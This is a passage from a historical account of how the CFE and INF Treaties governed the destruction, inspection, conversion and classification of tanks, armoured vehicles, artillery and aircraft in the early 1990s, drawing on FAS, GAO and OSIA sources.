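In December 1992 Ukraine, Russia, Belarus and Germany asked the group to consider cheaper procedures. In April 1993 Russia invited observers from the other treaty states to a military base outside Saint Petersburg. There, according to FAS's *Cost of TLE Reductions*, Russian warrant officers showed that a crew could disable a tank by cutting out the drive on only one side, and that partial cuts were enough to disable the turret ring and the gun barrel.

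On 11 May the Joint Consultative Group (1993) approved new procedures for tanks and armoured vehicles. States could still use the old ones. The changes to severing a tank were substantial:

| Part of the tank | Original requirement | Lightest new option |
|---|---|---|
| Breech | Weld the block to the ring, or cut one side of the ring | Weld as before, or cut a slot along half of one side of the breech block |
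| Gun tube | Cut in two within 100 mm of the breech ring | Cut a slot 150 mm long within 1,000 mm of the breech ring |
| Trunnion | Cut one trunnion and its mount | No change |
| Turret opening | Cut out two sections | Cut out one section |
| Final drive openings | Cut out both | Cut out one |

The gas that drives a shell would escape through a slot in the tube, and a welded patch would have to withstand the pressure of firing. The single drive cut is easier to question. A tank with one working track cannot fight, so the Russian demonstration achieved its aim. But the treaty's standard was that nobody could restore the tank, and a repair crew would have only one side of the hull to rebuild.

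The new rules for explosives no longer prescribed the exact position of each charge, and they allowed crews to blow up the hull, turret and gun separately. But they listed more of the damage that had to result, including the destruction of the engine's mounting area. This was closer to the Protocol's principle of specifying the result and leaving the method to the state.

For armoured vehicles, the May decision also required only one drive opening or front gearbox mounting instead of two. It allowed deformation for the first time, provided the crew compressed the hull by at least 20 per cent at three points.

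Germany wanted a faster way to destroy its lightly armoured vehicles and proposed a large machine nicknamed the "cheese slicer" or "cookie cutter". The Joint Consultative Group (1993) approved it on 29 June. The machine had to crush and cut the whole vehicle into pieces no larger than 500 by 500 by 1,000 millimetres. Because serial numbers could not be expected to survive this, the other states gave up their right to record them after destruction and received the right to watch the machine continuously. Germany's procedure was cheaper for the owner and more destructive than the original cuts, so a change made to save money did not have to weaken the standard.

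The Joint Consultative Group (1994) extended the same kind of flexibility to artillery by approving Poland's proposal to destroy towed guns by smashing, a method the original Protocol did not allow. The decision required visible damage to the tube and breech and enough damage to the trails to make them useless. FAS dates the approval to 1993, but the decision is dated 8 March 1994.

In May 1994 the Joint Consultative Group (1994) also relaxed the rules for cutting up artillery. A crew could now cut a gun tube up to two metres from the breech ring, twenty times the original distance. One of the new options for the breech was a groove only 10 millimetres deep. The crew still had to damage the tube, the breech and a trunnion, so an army could not restore the gun by replacing one part.

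The last major change covered weapons that war or neglect had already wrecked. Armenia and Azerbaijan had wanted credit for equipment destroyed in their fighting, but the treaty had no provision for battlefield losses, according to FAS's *Reduction Years*. Departing Russian troops had left behind equipment fit only for scrap. In July 1995, four months before the deadline, the Joint Consultative Group (1995) agreed that a state could count a derelict or combat-damaged weapon as reduced if the damage was as severe as an approved procedure would have caused.

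This decision also relaxed the presentation rule. If a wreck could not arrive in one piece, the state could bring its major parts together. To prevent states from claiming credit for assorted scrap, the group limited the procedure to 300 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles and 45 aircraft and helicopters per state, or 2 per cent of the state's total permitted holdings if that was more. If inspectors found the damage too light, the state could damage the weapon further during the inspection.

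### Could a severed tank return to service?

A good workshop with enough time and money could probably have restored some severed tanks. It would have needed a new gun and either a new turret or a rebuilt trunnion mount. It would also have had to weld new steel into the hull, shaped accurately enough for the turret to turn and the drive to fit. Tanks cut under the lightest rules of 1993 would have needed less new steel but the same kind of work.

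A government probably had little reason to rebuild a cut tank. A state below its ceiling could legally build a new one, and a state that wanted to exceed its ceiling would have found it much easier to hide an intact tank than to rebuild a cut one in secret. Many cut tanks were also melted down, although the Protocol allowed states to dispose of the debris and did not require them to melt it.

The evidence on how carefully states made the cuts is mixed. None of the four American ambiguities concerned a cut that was too short or in the wrong place. But GAO's *Conventional Arms Control* (1993), from the audit office of the U.S. Congress, found that some countries had failed to follow proper procedures. An inspector could at least see a bad cut and ask the owner to correct it.

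Salvaged parts returned to service, as the treaty allowed. StrategyPage's *Peace Time* (2009) reports that scrapping each tank under the treaty took two to three days. The scrappers sold many engines as spares for remaining vehicles of the same type and removed many electrical parts intact. StrategyPage is a secondary source, but its account fits the Protocol's rules on salvage.

The six OT-64 personnel carriers that American inspectors found without turrets at Trencin in September 1993 may be another example. The Czech escorts said that technicians had removed the turrets before the treaty was signed, as part of a programme to modify BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles. If the turrets were fitted to the BMP-1s, they outlasted the carriers they came from.

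The negotiators listed parts that a state could not reuse. For example, it could not keep the turret of a destroyed tank and build a new tank around it. But it could put the old engine in a new tank or keep it as a spare for the tanks it still had. The Protocol did not limit how many spare parts a state could save this way, so an army that scrapped a thousand tanks could have kept up to a thousand spare engines.

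## What did inspectors do at a destruction site?

Inspectors at a destruction site identified each weapon, checked how its owner destroyed it, and signed a report with the owner's representative. Inspections under the INF Treaty involved two governments, and neither could destroy a missile unless the other's inspectors were there. The CFE Treaty let every member send inspectors but did not require any of them to.

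### The On-Site Inspection Agency

The United States had very little practice at inspections. In 1987 it carried out one inspection under the Stockholm Document, a European agreement on large military exercises. The INF Treaty entitled the two sides to more than 340 inspections in its first full year, according to Harahan.

In January 1988 President Reagan told the Defense Department to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke Russian and had served as army attaché to the Soviet Union. He started on 1 February, and about 40 staff joined him a week later in temporary offices in Washington. Officials expected the work to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

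The agency sent American inspectors to Soviet sites and escorted Soviet inspectors around American ones. It recruited Russian linguists, former attachés, and officers who had served in Pershing and cruise missile units. The FBI chose the agency's deputy director for counterintelligence, presumably because visiting inspectors might try to learn about more than missiles. The Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Center provided both inspectors and escorts.

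The American agency later took on the CFE Treaty and several others. It grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, according to Harahan's encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

### An INF inspection, from notice to signature

At least 30 days before an elimination, the owner told the other side which facility it would use and when it expected to start and finish. Work could not begin without the inspectors, so the start date was in effect their arrival date. The inspecting side then gave at least 72 hours' notice before its team entered the country.

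American teams bound for the western Soviet Union usually gathered in Frankfurt and flew to Moscow. Those bound for the east gathered at Yokota Air Base, near Tokyo, and flew to Ulan-Ude. The host country examined their equipment, provided transport, food and lodging, and escorted them throughout.

Inspections took a lot of organising. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who managed Soviet visits in the western United States, planned for each elimination to last about ten days. He estimated that three-quarters of his work was logistics, such as finding secure rooms and arranging meals. At first his office had to borrow vehicles from Travis Air Force Base in California and promise to pay later.

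Inspectors compared the weapons at the site with the owner's notification. Immediately before destruction began, one inspector recorded the type and number of items, and the team could look inside the launch canisters first. The team could also bring tape measures, scales and radiation detectors. A photograph in Harahan's book shows a Soviet inspector reading the scales before a Pershing II elimination in Texas. Weighing helped because an empty motor case can look much like a full one from outside.

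If the crew was going to burn a rocket stage, an inspector also checked it for data-collecting instruments at this point and began the continuous watch. Without the watch, the owner could have fitted instruments after the check or swapped the stage.

Inspectors who saw a departure from the agreed procedure could point it out to their escorts, but the treaty gave them no power to stop the crew. They could not take photographs themselves. If they wanted a photograph, the host took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.

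The inspectors had more influence at the end, because their team leader and the owner both had to sign the written confirmation. Lieutenant Colonel Terry Corneil signed the confirmation for the last SS-20 launchers and transporters at Sarny on 28 May 1991.

The INF Treaty allowed up to 20 inspectors on an elimination team, but most of the teams whose size Harahan gives were smaller. Twelve Soviet inspectors attended the first elimination in Texas in September 1988. Nine Americans saw the last SS-12 destroyed at Saryozek in July 1989, and ten saw the last SS-23 launchers destroyed at Stan'kovo that October. The teams were larger at the final ceremonies in May 1991, when 18 Soviet inspectors went to Texas and 20 Americans went to Kapustin Yar.

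In the treaty's first three years, the agency sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations and escorted 64 Soviet teams at American ones. Seventeen of the Soviet visits were to Davis-Monthan. On average, the Soviet Union destroyed about 14 missiles for each American visit and the United States destroyed about 13 for each Soviet visit, although some teams watched only the destruction of launchers.

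These inspections gave good evidence that the owner had destroyed a missile of the declared type. A stage that burned for half a minute had evidently been full of fuel. They gave weaker evidence that the missile had ever been fit for use, because the owner could remove the guidance system and the warhead before sending the missile to the site. But this mattered little when both sides had to eliminate every missile, working or not.

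The Elimination Protocol, as the Federation of American Scientists reproduces it, did not require inspectors to record serial numbers. Because the treaty's limit was zero, it did not matter which SS-20 they had seen destroyed.

### A CFE inspection, from notice to signature

The CFE Treaty needed a different system because states destroyed far more weapons, at more sites, over a longer time. Section X of its *Protocol on Inspection* divided the work into reporting periods of 30 to 90 days. At least 15 days before each period began, the owner had to tell every other member which weapons it would reduce and where, which procedures it would use, and when inspectors had to arrive to see the weapons intact.

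The owner also had to name the units that the weapons came from, so another team could later visit those units and check whether their holdings had fallen.

The owner could not refuse an inspection. A team could arrive or leave at any time during the reporting period or the three days after it, and could stay throughout and watch all the work. The team could not delay the work, and the owner did not have to accept more than one team at a time at each site.

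Before the crew started, inspectors could record each weapon's factory serial number or put their own marks on it, then look for the same number or marks on the wreckage. The treaty doesn't explain why it allowed marks as well, but they would have helped if a weapon's number was missing or if inspectors suspected the owner of stamping one number on two hulls.

The owner also kept a working register at the site, listing each item's serial number and the dates when the crew started and finished work on it. The owner had to keep the required parts of each destroyed weapon for at least three days after the reporting period, unless inspectors had already finished checking them.

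Inspectors could take their own photographs and measure anything that was in doubt. One person from each side confirmed each measurement immediately. Before leaving, the team wrote a standard report that listed the weapons, the procedures it had seen and the serial numbers it had recorded. The host had an hour to add comments and countersign. Within seven days of the end of the reporting period, the country that owned the weapons told all the other treaty members what it had reduced.

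Inspectors relied heavily on serial numbers, as the first American-led reduction inspection shows. On 6 August 1992, Lieutenant Colonel John Pesterfield and his nine-person team, which included him, visited a repair plant at Wuensdorf, Germany. According to *U.S. Baseline Reduction Inspections*, they recorded the serial numbers of 100 armoured vehicles and watched the crew destroy two, a BMP-1 and a BTR-60. Pesterfield signed his report two days later and left the other 98 for a second team to check at the end of the 30-day period.

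An inspector could therefore confirm the destruction of a vehicle without seeing anyone cut it. The cuts were visible on the severed hull, and its number identified it as the vehicle that the first team had seen whole. This saved weeks of waiting, but it worked only if the number survived, so it would not have worked for the German machine that cut vehicles into small pieces.

A serial number match proved only that the owner had destroyed a particular vehicle. Inspectors could not tell from the match whether the vehicle had recently been in service or had stood in a yard for ten years, or whether the owner had other vehicles that it had not declared.

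### How NATO shared out the visits

Under the CFE Treaty, more than a dozen governments might want to visit the same site, whereas the INF Treaty had only two parties. NATO's Verification Coordinating Committee therefore chose which country would lead each of the alliance's teams, and the others supplied inspectors. Pesterfield's team had five Americans, an Italian, a Belgian, a Canadian and a Briton. The committee also kept each team's data for the next team, which another country might lead. For instance, another country led the second visit to Wuensdorf, but its team had the Americans' list of serial numbers.

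Leading a team was expensive, and many governments declined to do it, partly because the eastern states at first destroyed small batches of weapons over 30-day periods, so NATO had to send teams often. Colonel Smith, of the American agency's European operations, suggested smaller teams and recommended that states destroy larger batches over the full 90 days that the treaty allowed.

The United States wanted at least one American on every NATO reduction team and accepted the lead whenever the committee offered it. In the treaty's first 120 days, Americans led five of NATO's 23 reduction teams, in Germany, Ukraine, Poland and Bulgaria, and joined twelve others, but six had no American. In the years that followed, the agency also lent individual inspectors to teams led by other countries, and Americans took part in about 70 per cent of reduction inspections.

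The treaty capped the number of inspections at working military bases but not at reduction sites. According to FAS's analysis of the inspection rules, a state could inspect bases in any one member of its own group no more than five times a year, but the former Warsaw Pact states could inspect each other's reductions as often as they liked. Some of them were as interested in their neighbours' forces as in NATO's.

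In the autumn of 1993 Major Henry Storey led a NATO team to Trencin, in Slovakia, to check the wreckage of 50 OT-64 personnel carriers. He found that a Hungarian team had confirmed the destruction of 44 of them nine days earlier. NATO teams had already had this problem at other sites, where they found that the owner had scrapped the remains. A state no longer had to keep the parts once a team had finished inspecting them, which helps explain how one country's visit could lead to the loss of evidence that another wanted to see.

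NATO had tried to stop eastern governments from leading inspections within their own group. In January 1993, its committee met representatives of all the CFE states and offered eastern inspectors places on teams led by NATO countries if their governments gave up the practice. NATO also agreed to share VERITY, its database of reduction inspections. The offer was attractive because eastern governments could take part without paying to lead a team. But the plan did not end the practice, as the dispute at Trencin showed about nine months later.

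### Did a weapon count if nobody watched?

A tank could count as reduced under the CFE Treaty even if no foreign inspector had seen it. The *Protocol on Inspection* gave other members the right to inspect reductions but did not require them to.

The INF Treaty was stricter about missiles and their launchers, but it made an exception for training equipment. The owner gave 30 days' notice of a date and place where inspectors could examine the finished work. Under the Elimination Protocol (Federation of American Scientists copy), the equipment counted as eliminated once that date had passed and the owner had sent its notification, whether or not inspectors had visited.

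The CFE rule sensibly let states reduce equipment without a foreign witness. Otherwise, a state could have missed its deadline because no other state wanted to pay for an inspection team. Cheating was still risky, since the owner rarely knew which sites others would visit. If inspectors at a working base later found a tank that its owner had reported as reduced, they could check whether the crew had made the required cuts.

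The available totals do not show how many reductions inspectors saw. In *When the Past Meets the Future*, Zellner and Dunay credit the CFE Treaty with about 3,000 on-site inspections and the elimination of 58,000 weapons by the late 1990s. But the 3,000 inspections include visits to working bases, and a single reduction inspection could cover anything from a few vehicles to a hundred.

NATO inspectors had no right to watch the destruction of one large group of weapons. In 1991 the Soviet Union promised to reduce at least 14,500 weapons that it had moved east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. FAS notes that NATO could monitor this work only by satellite. The Soviet Union agreed to make the work easy to see from above, but satellite images could not show a serial number or the depth of a cut.

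### Disputes at the sites

Soviet inspectors at Davis-Monthan twice found American equipment that looked different from what they expected. On one visit they noticed that the training versions of the cruise missile differed, and that one contained a fuel bladder. They spent about an hour asking why. Boyd and the Air Force staff explained that crews used the trainers to practise different tasks, including fuelling.

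On another visit, the inspectors saw launch canisters 20 inches shorter than the ones in the official photographs. Boyd inferred that they suspected the United States of having more models of the missile than it had declared, which he said it did not. The inspectors noted in their report that the trainers differed, but they did not record either matter as an ambiguity, according to his interview in Harahan's book. The inspectors could detect the difference from the photographs, but they had to rely on the Americans to explain it.

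CFE teams also had to try to settle any doubt on the spot. If they could not, they put the question, the host's answer and any photographs into the report and left the matter to their governments. Recording an ambiguity did not stop the work. After Gallagher questioned the missing turrets at Trencin, his team went on to confirm the destruction of three OT-62s, including two of the vehicles that lacked turrets.

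The argument over dismantled tanks that had begun at Dabrowa Gornicza came up again in March 1994, when Lieutenant Colonel Fred Busing arrived at Novy Jicin, in the Czech Republic. Technicians had already taken 15 T-55s apart and started on 14 more. All the required parts were there, but Busing recorded an ambiguity because they were no longer assembled. The Czechs answered much as the Poles had 17 months earlier, saying that every tank was complete even if it was in pieces. The states evidently still interpreted "complete assembly" differently.

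Some of the friction came from American strictness. The National Security Council had instructed American teams to apply the CFE Treaty without deviation, and eastern escorts complained when the teams arrived late at night or at weekends. American commanders in Europe made similar complaints about the agency's insistence on exact times when foreign teams came to inspect them. One Bulgarian inspector thought that the treaty had achieved its main goal when governments signed it and that inspections were merely a formality.

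The agency had a practical reason for being strict. NATO gave each team a three-day slot, so a team that waited until morning might have prevented another from making its visit. *U.S. Baseline Reduction Inspections* quotes Major General Robert Parker, who by then ran the agency, as writing that he "would not apologize for OSIA standards of inspection". He thought that following the treaty text exactly left nobody in doubt about each side's obligations.

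American inspectors had more trouble at working military bases than at reduction sites. *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue* covers 51 inspections of bases and other areas during the three years of reductions. Team leaders recorded seven ambiguities, all because escorts had kept inspectors out of part of a site. At Marina Gorka, in Belarus, the escorts handed over a diagram that left out part of the base, then refused to let the team into the missing areas. None of the four ambiguities recorded at reduction sites concerned access. A state destroying tanks had good reason to let inspectors see them, because it wanted the other members to accept its count.

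## What could a state convert or keep instead of destroying?

The CFE Treaty let a state keep some of its surplus weapons if it first made them unfit to fight. It could rebuild tanks and armoured vehicles for civilian work, put weapons on display, use them for target practice or train mechanics on them. It could also claim credit for weapons it had lost in accidents. Each of these options had a quota, and most required a crew to damage the weapon at a reduction site, where foreign inspectors could watch. The required damage depended on the new use, because a bulldozer has to drive and a tank in a museum should look whole.

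### Turning a tank into a bulldozer

Conversion had two stages. In the first, a crew removed the weapon from the vehicle. On a tank, they took off the turret and disabled the gun with the same cuts used to destroy a tank by severing. They then cut away the upper front of the hull. The Protocol's conversion rules, which FAS reproduces, required them to remove the roof between the sloping front plate and the middle of the turret opening, at least the top 200 millimetres of the sides (100 on a T-64 or T-72), and at least the top third of the front plate.

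This removed the front half of the turret opening, so nobody could fit a new turret without rebuilding the hull. Unlike the cuts for severing, it did not touch the final drives, which the converted vehicle needed to move.

On an armoured vehicle, the crew cut off the roof of the troop compartment and at least the top 300 millimetres of its walls, which left any passengers exposed to fire from above. If it was an infantry fighting vehicle or carried a heavy gun, they also removed the turret and disabled the gun.

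The vehicle stopped counting against the ceiling once the crew had finished these cuts and the state had notified the other members, even if rebuilding had not begun. According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction*, the Soviet Union was the main supporter of conversion and argued for this rule because it had to reduce many vehicles in 40 months and did not want to wait for them to be rebuilt before counting them as reduced.

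In the second stage, the state rebuilt the vehicle for one of 14 civilian uses:

- towing heavy loads, as a general-purpose prime mover
- bulldozing
- firefighting
- lifting, as a crane
- supplying power
- crushing minerals
- quarrying
- rescue
- evacuating casualties
- transport
- work on oil rigs
- cleaning up oil and chemical spills
- breaking ice, as a tracked prime mover
- environmental work

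Inspectors had no right to watch the rebuilding. They could examine the finished vehicles, and the state that owned them had to accept up to ten such inspections a year. At this stage inspectors were mainly checking the vehicle's purpose, since other inspectors had already been able to watch the gun and upper hull being cut.

A state that gave up on a conversion after the first stage had to destroy the vehicle within the treaty's time limit for conversions. Most of the remaining work would presumably have been cutting out the final drives. The state had to keep reporting the vehicle to the other members until it had finished the conversion or destroyed the vehicle. FAS considers the duty to destroy important because, together with the reporting, it kept the state accountable for vehicles that no longer counted against its ceiling.

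### Which vehicles, and how many

The original list of convertible vehicles had six tanks (the T-54, T-55, T-62, T-64, T-72 and Leopard 1) and three other armored vehicles (the BMP-1, BTR-60 and OT-64). The West German Leopard 1 was the only NATO design, which fits the FAS account of who wanted conversion. The American M-47 tanks scrapped at Buccino and the T-34s that Hungary presented in 1993 did not qualify for conversion.

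CFE members could add vehicles or civilian uses through the Joint Consultative Group, and such changes counted as minor technical matters. But FAS notes that the group decided only by consensus, so any member could block an addition.

When it signed the CFE treaty, each state gave notice of the maximum number of tanks it would hold. It could convert up to 5.7 per cent of that number, with a limit of 750 tanks, or 150 tanks if that was more.

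| Notified maximum holding of tanks | 5.7 per cent of it | Number the state could convert |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 114 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 570 | 570 |
| 20,000 | 1,140 | 750 |

The last row is only an illustration, because no single state could hold more than 13,300 tanks. For armoured vehicles, the quota was 15 per cent of the notified maximum (up to 3,000) or 150, whichever was greater.

The negotiators seem to have set the upper limits on conversion with the Soviet Union in mind. Its successors later shared out a limit of 13,150 tanks, and 5.7 per cent of that is 749.55, just under the conversion limit of 750. The conversion limit of 3,000 armoured vehicles is exactly 15 per cent of the 20,000 that any one state could hold.

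The minimum allowance of 150 conversions favoured small states. It applied to any state allowed fewer than about 2,630 tanks, so a state allowed 300 could convert 150 of them. Conversion could only have been a small part of the Soviet Union's reductions, because its limit of 750 tanks would have been less than 6 per cent of the 13,191 that the Warsaw Pact had to give up.

### Was conversion worth the money?

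The economic argument for converting tanks was that a state could use their expensive engines and strong chassis instead of selling them as scrap. Conversion was also politically attractive, because a government that had to give up weapons could show its public a fire engine instead of a pile of metal. In their introduction to the 1995 collection *Coping with Surplus Weapons*, Edward Laurance and Herbert Wulf call civilian reuse the most constructive approach and exporting the weapons the cheapest but most dangerous.

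They also warn that only a few kinds of equipment can be reused, such as radar, satellites, helicopters and trucks. Many weapons are inefficient and costly in civilian work because they were built to meet demanding military requirements. A tank working in a quarry, for example, would burn a lot of fuel moving armour it doesn't need there.

Converting a tank under the CFE treaty's rules was expensive. A crew had to disable the gun as thoroughly as on a tank they were destroying, then cut away a large part of the hull. They could leave the final drives alone, which saved some work, but the state still had to pay for the rebuilding and find someone who wanted the converted vehicle. A state could keep the engine even if it destroyed the tank. The lighter cuts approved in 1993 for destroying tanks probably made conversion look even more expensive by comparison.

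The states with the most eligible vehicles were also short of money. GAO's *Nations' Treaty Compliance and U.S. Cost Control* (1993) found that many former Warsaw Pact states had inflation and other economic problems that made it hard to budget for arms control. Private buyers might have paid for some of the work of converting the vehicles, but a buyer who only wanted a bulldozer could have bought an ordinary one.

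It is unclear how many vehicles states converted, which states did so, what it cost them or whether they made a profit. FAS describes destruction as the main way of reducing weapons and conversion as an option for a small portion of them. Its account includes a photograph of a conversion but no totals or prices. The number of vehicles should be in the members' own records, because when the treaty entered into force, each state had to say how many it planned to convert, and its advance notices had to give the number of vehicles and their new purpose.

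In 1991, the Soviet Union also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons east of the Urals by the end of 1995. Six weeks before the deadline, Russian general Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that Russia could not finish in time because of the expense. According to FAS's *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, he also argued that bad weather and a lack of maintenance had already made the weapons useless.

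In May 1996 the other members accepted a new Russian declaration that set a deadline of 2000. Russia would display the tanks and armoured vehicles that had stood in the open, with their engine covers raised, and experts could examine them at their own expense before Russia scrapped them. If conversion had been profitable, Russia would have had a strong reason to convert these vehicles instead of leaving them to rust.

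### Did a converted tank keep its military value?

The main objection to conversion was that the state kept a heavy tracked vehicle that could still drive. Armies also use bulldozers, cranes, prime movers and vehicles for evacuating casualties. FAS acknowledges that several of the 14 uses could be military but says the negotiators clearly understood that the vehicles were for civilians. The Protocol barred states from putting converted vehicles into service with their conventional armed forces.

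That ban was hard to enforce. Once a state reported a conversion finished, it no longer had to list the vehicle in its data exchanges, and other members could inspect the results only a few times a year. Inspectors visiting a military base might have noticed a converted tank working there, but they could not have searched every construction yard.

This weakness did not matter much. A converted tank had lost its gun, its turret and the front half of its turret opening, and its owner would have needed a heavy workshop to make it a tank again. Its remaining military use was as a support vehicle, such as a bulldozer or crane. The treaty did not limit these, so a state that wanted more of them for its army could buy them.

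A state might also have stopped after the first stage and stored the cut hulls as a reserve, since they no longer counted as tanks. But the hulls had no guns, and the state had to keep reporting them and eventually convert or destroy them.

### Museums, firing ranges and classrooms

States could also keep some weapons for display, target practice or training. The percentages in the table are shares of the maximum holdings that a state notified at signature.

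| Option | Weapons covered | Quota for each state | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static display | All five categories | 1 per cent in each category, or 8 if greater | Disable the fuel tanks, engine and weapons |
| Ground targets | Tanks, armoured vehicles, self-propelled artillery | 2.5 per cent of tanks and of armoured vehicles; 50 pieces of self-propelled artillery | Disable the breech, one trunnion and the drive |
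| Ground instruction | Combat aircraft, attack helicopters | 5 per cent in each category | Cut an aircraft in two or disable other listed parts; cut off a helicopter's tail |
| Target drones | Combat aircraft | 200 | Shoot the aircraft down in flight and send evidence within 90 days |
| Accidents | All five categories | 1.5 per cent in each category | Report the loss within 7 days and send evidence within 90 days |

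A tank disabled for static display could look almost untouched. The crew made the fuel tanks unable to hold fuel, then either removed the engine and transmission and damaged their mounts, or filled the engine compartment with concrete or resin. If the main gun had a calibre of at least 75 millimetres, they welded the mechanisms that turned and raised it. If a mechanism used a toothed ring or rack, they also had to cut three consecutive teeth from it on each side of the driving gear. They filled the barrels of smaller guns with concrete or resin.

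Each state could also keep two items of every existing type in working order for museums. A state with ten types of tank could display 20 working tanks, too few to worry its neighbours.

A tank used as a ground target kept more of its outward shape than one destroyed by severing, because the crew did not have to cut the gun tube or the turret opening. The crew still had to disable the breech, cut one trunnion and its mount, and cut out both final drives. Gunners would then damage the tank further by shooting at it.

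A state could keep an aircraft for training mechanics if it disabled the aircraft in one of three ways. It could cut the fuselage in two through the central wing area. It could remove the engines, ruin their mounts, and fill or remove the fuel tanks. Or it could strip out all the armament, remove the tail fin, ruin the fin's mounts and fill every fuel tank but one. The remaining tank presumably let trainees run the engines on the ground.

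The quotas for display, targets and training were probably a precaution, though the FAS commentary does not explain them. Weapons kept for these uses stayed more complete than destroyed ones, and a state could have repaired some of them. The quotas limited how much it could gain by doing so. Weapons already in museums, on firing ranges or in classrooms when the treaty was signed were exempt.

### Drones and crashes

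Target drones and accidents were harder to check because the loss did not have to happen at a reduction site. According to FAS, the negotiators could not agree on a right to inspect target drone shootdowns, so they limited the number of drones and required documentary evidence. The owner's forces had to shoot the aircraft down, but if they missed and it then self-destructed, it still counted as reduced. If other members had doubts about an aircraft, it did not count until they had settled the matter.

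States readily agreed to give credit for equipment lost in accidents, since armies and air forces lose some in ordinary training. They did not require photographs because many aircraft crash at sea. The accident rule was the only one that gave credit for weapons lost before the treaty entered into force, because members applied it provisionally from signature.

Without a limit, a state could have reported weapons as lost and hidden them. The limit of 1.5 per cent kept that risk small, but it also made the rule little help to a state at war, because a state allowed 220 tanks could report only three as lost.

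The seven-day limit for reporting caused at least one dispute. GAO found that two countries, which it did not name, had reported plane crashes late and still wanted the aircraft to count. Late reports made it harder for others to check what had happened, but the two countries had some reason to complain, because the aircraft had been lost either way.

By using every option, a state with a maximum of 10,000 tanks could have avoided the ordinary destruction of 1,070 tanks. It could have converted 570, displayed 100, used 250 as targets and claimed 150 as accidental losses. With a maximum of 10,000 armoured vehicles, the total would have been 2,000, three-quarters of them conversions.

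## How did the CFE Treaty decide which weapons counted?

The CFE Treaty defined its five categories of weapon mostly by physical features, such as weight and gun calibre. It also exempted some weapons because of who held them or what they were for, and these exemptions caused more trouble than the definitions. The worst dispute, over weapons that the Soviet Union had assigned to its navy, held up ratification for the first half of 1991.

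### Where a tank began

Article II of the CFE Treaty, in the text published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, defined a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could rotate 360 degrees. It also described tanks more loosely, as vehicles with heavy firepower, good protection and high mobility that were not meant mainly to carry troops. A wheeled vehicle counted as a tank only if it was new to service and met all the other criteria.

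The weight excluded ammunition, fuel, crew, tools and removable armour. This gave each model one figure, whatever it happened to be carrying.

Armoured combat vehicles fell into three classes:

| Class | Purpose | Gun | Minimum weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured personnel carrier | Carries an infantry squad | As a rule, under 20 mm | None |
| Armoured infantry fighting vehicle | Carries an infantry squad, which can normally fire from inside | Cannon of at least 20 mm | None |
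| Heavy armament combat vehicle | Any other armoured vehicle with a heavy gun, except a tank | At least 75 mm | 6 tonnes |

A vehicle's class mattered because some classes had lower limits within each group's overall limit of 30,000 armoured vehicles. No more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or heavy armament vehicles, and no more than 1,500 of those could be heavy armament vehicles.

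The treaty also listed existing vehicles by name, and these lists show how the thresholds worked. The British AFV 432 was a personnel carrier, but the version with a 30-millimetre Rarden cannon was an infantry fighting vehicle. The Soviet ISU-152, an assault gun from the Second World War, was heavier than many tanks and had a 152-millimetre gun, but it counted as a heavy armament vehicle, presumably because the gun was mounted in the hull and could not turn all the way round. The Soviet PT-76 and the British Scorpion had rotating turrets and 76-millimetre guns but were too light to be tanks.

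The treaty's lists class the American M-24 light tank as a heavy armament vehicle, but they class the NM-116, a Norwegian rebuild of the M-24 with a larger gun, as a tank. The lists do not give a reason, but the M-24 was probably just under the 16.5-tonne minimum for a tank and the NM-116 above it.

A vehicle's purpose could matter more than its specifications. The Soviet BMP-3 has a 100-millimetre gun in a turning turret and weighs more than 18 tonnes when loaded, which makes it similar to a tank. But the treaty counted it as an infantry fighting vehicle because its main job was to carry infantry.

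### Look-alikes

Armies build many special vehicles, such as command posts and radio vehicles, on the chassis of a troop carrier. The treaty called such a vehicle a look-alike if it resembled the troop carrier from outside, had no cannon or gun of 20 millimetres or more, and could not carry an infantry squad. States had to report their look-alikes, but these did not count against the ceilings. Inspectors at a base could have a look-alike's doors or hatches opened and look in from outside to check that a squad would not fit.

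How the treaty classified an American M113 depended on what was inside it. An M113 with seats for a squad was a personnel carrier and counted. One used as a command post or to carry an 81-millimetre mortar was a look-alike. If it carried a 120-millimetre mortar, the mortar counted as artillery, because that category started at 100 millimetres. An M113 ambulance was neither a combat vehicle nor a look-alike, out of respect for the Geneva Convention.

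An M113 with TOW anti-tank missiles was also a look-alike, even though it was probably more dangerous to a tank than the troop carrier that did count. The negotiators were presumably more worried about vehicles that could carry infantry forward in an attack.

One Soviet vehicle, the MT-LB, could become a look-alike with a very small change. A crew removed the squad's seats on the left and welded ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. They could do this outside a reduction site, but had to do it within the 40 months allowed for reductions. An unmodified MT-LB still counted as a personnel carrier. A workshop could have reversed the change with a cutting torch and a set of seats, so other states had to rely on later inspections to detect a reversal.

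### Why the treaty needed a list as well

The definitions contained phrases such as "as a rule" and "primarily", which states could dispute. The Protocol on Existing Types made disputes less likely by naming the models that states already had. It also meant that an inspector who recognised a T-72 did not have to weigh it. Every version of a listed tank counted as a tank, so a state could not escape the limit by introducing a slightly different model. Every version of a listed personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle also counted, except those on the look-alike list.

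Each state gave the others photographs of its listed weapons from the side, the front and above. Each photograph had to include a measuring rod marked in half-metres. For look-alikes, the state also had to photograph the inside. A state needed to photograph only one example of each type, plus any versions that looked significantly different from the outside.

When a new type or version entered service in the treaty area, its owner had to notify the other states and send the same photographs and data. Within 60 days, the states had to start updating the list through the Joint Consultative Group. An update was not an amendment, so national parliaments did not have to ratify it.

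A new tank that met the treaty's definition counted even if a member blocked its entry on the list, because Article III applied the ceilings to every weapon that met a definition. The list made known weapons quick to classify, and the definitions also covered weapons that nobody had built yet.

### Weapons that the treaty left out

Article III excluded seven groups of weapons from the count if the state was following its normal practice. For example, a state could not suddenly declare a thousand working tanks to be a historical collection.

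| Excluded weapons | Main conditions | What the owner reported |
|---|---|---|
| In manufacture, including factory tests | Normal practice | Nothing |
| Used only for research and development | Normal practice | Yearly totals |
| In historical collections | Normal practice | Nothing |
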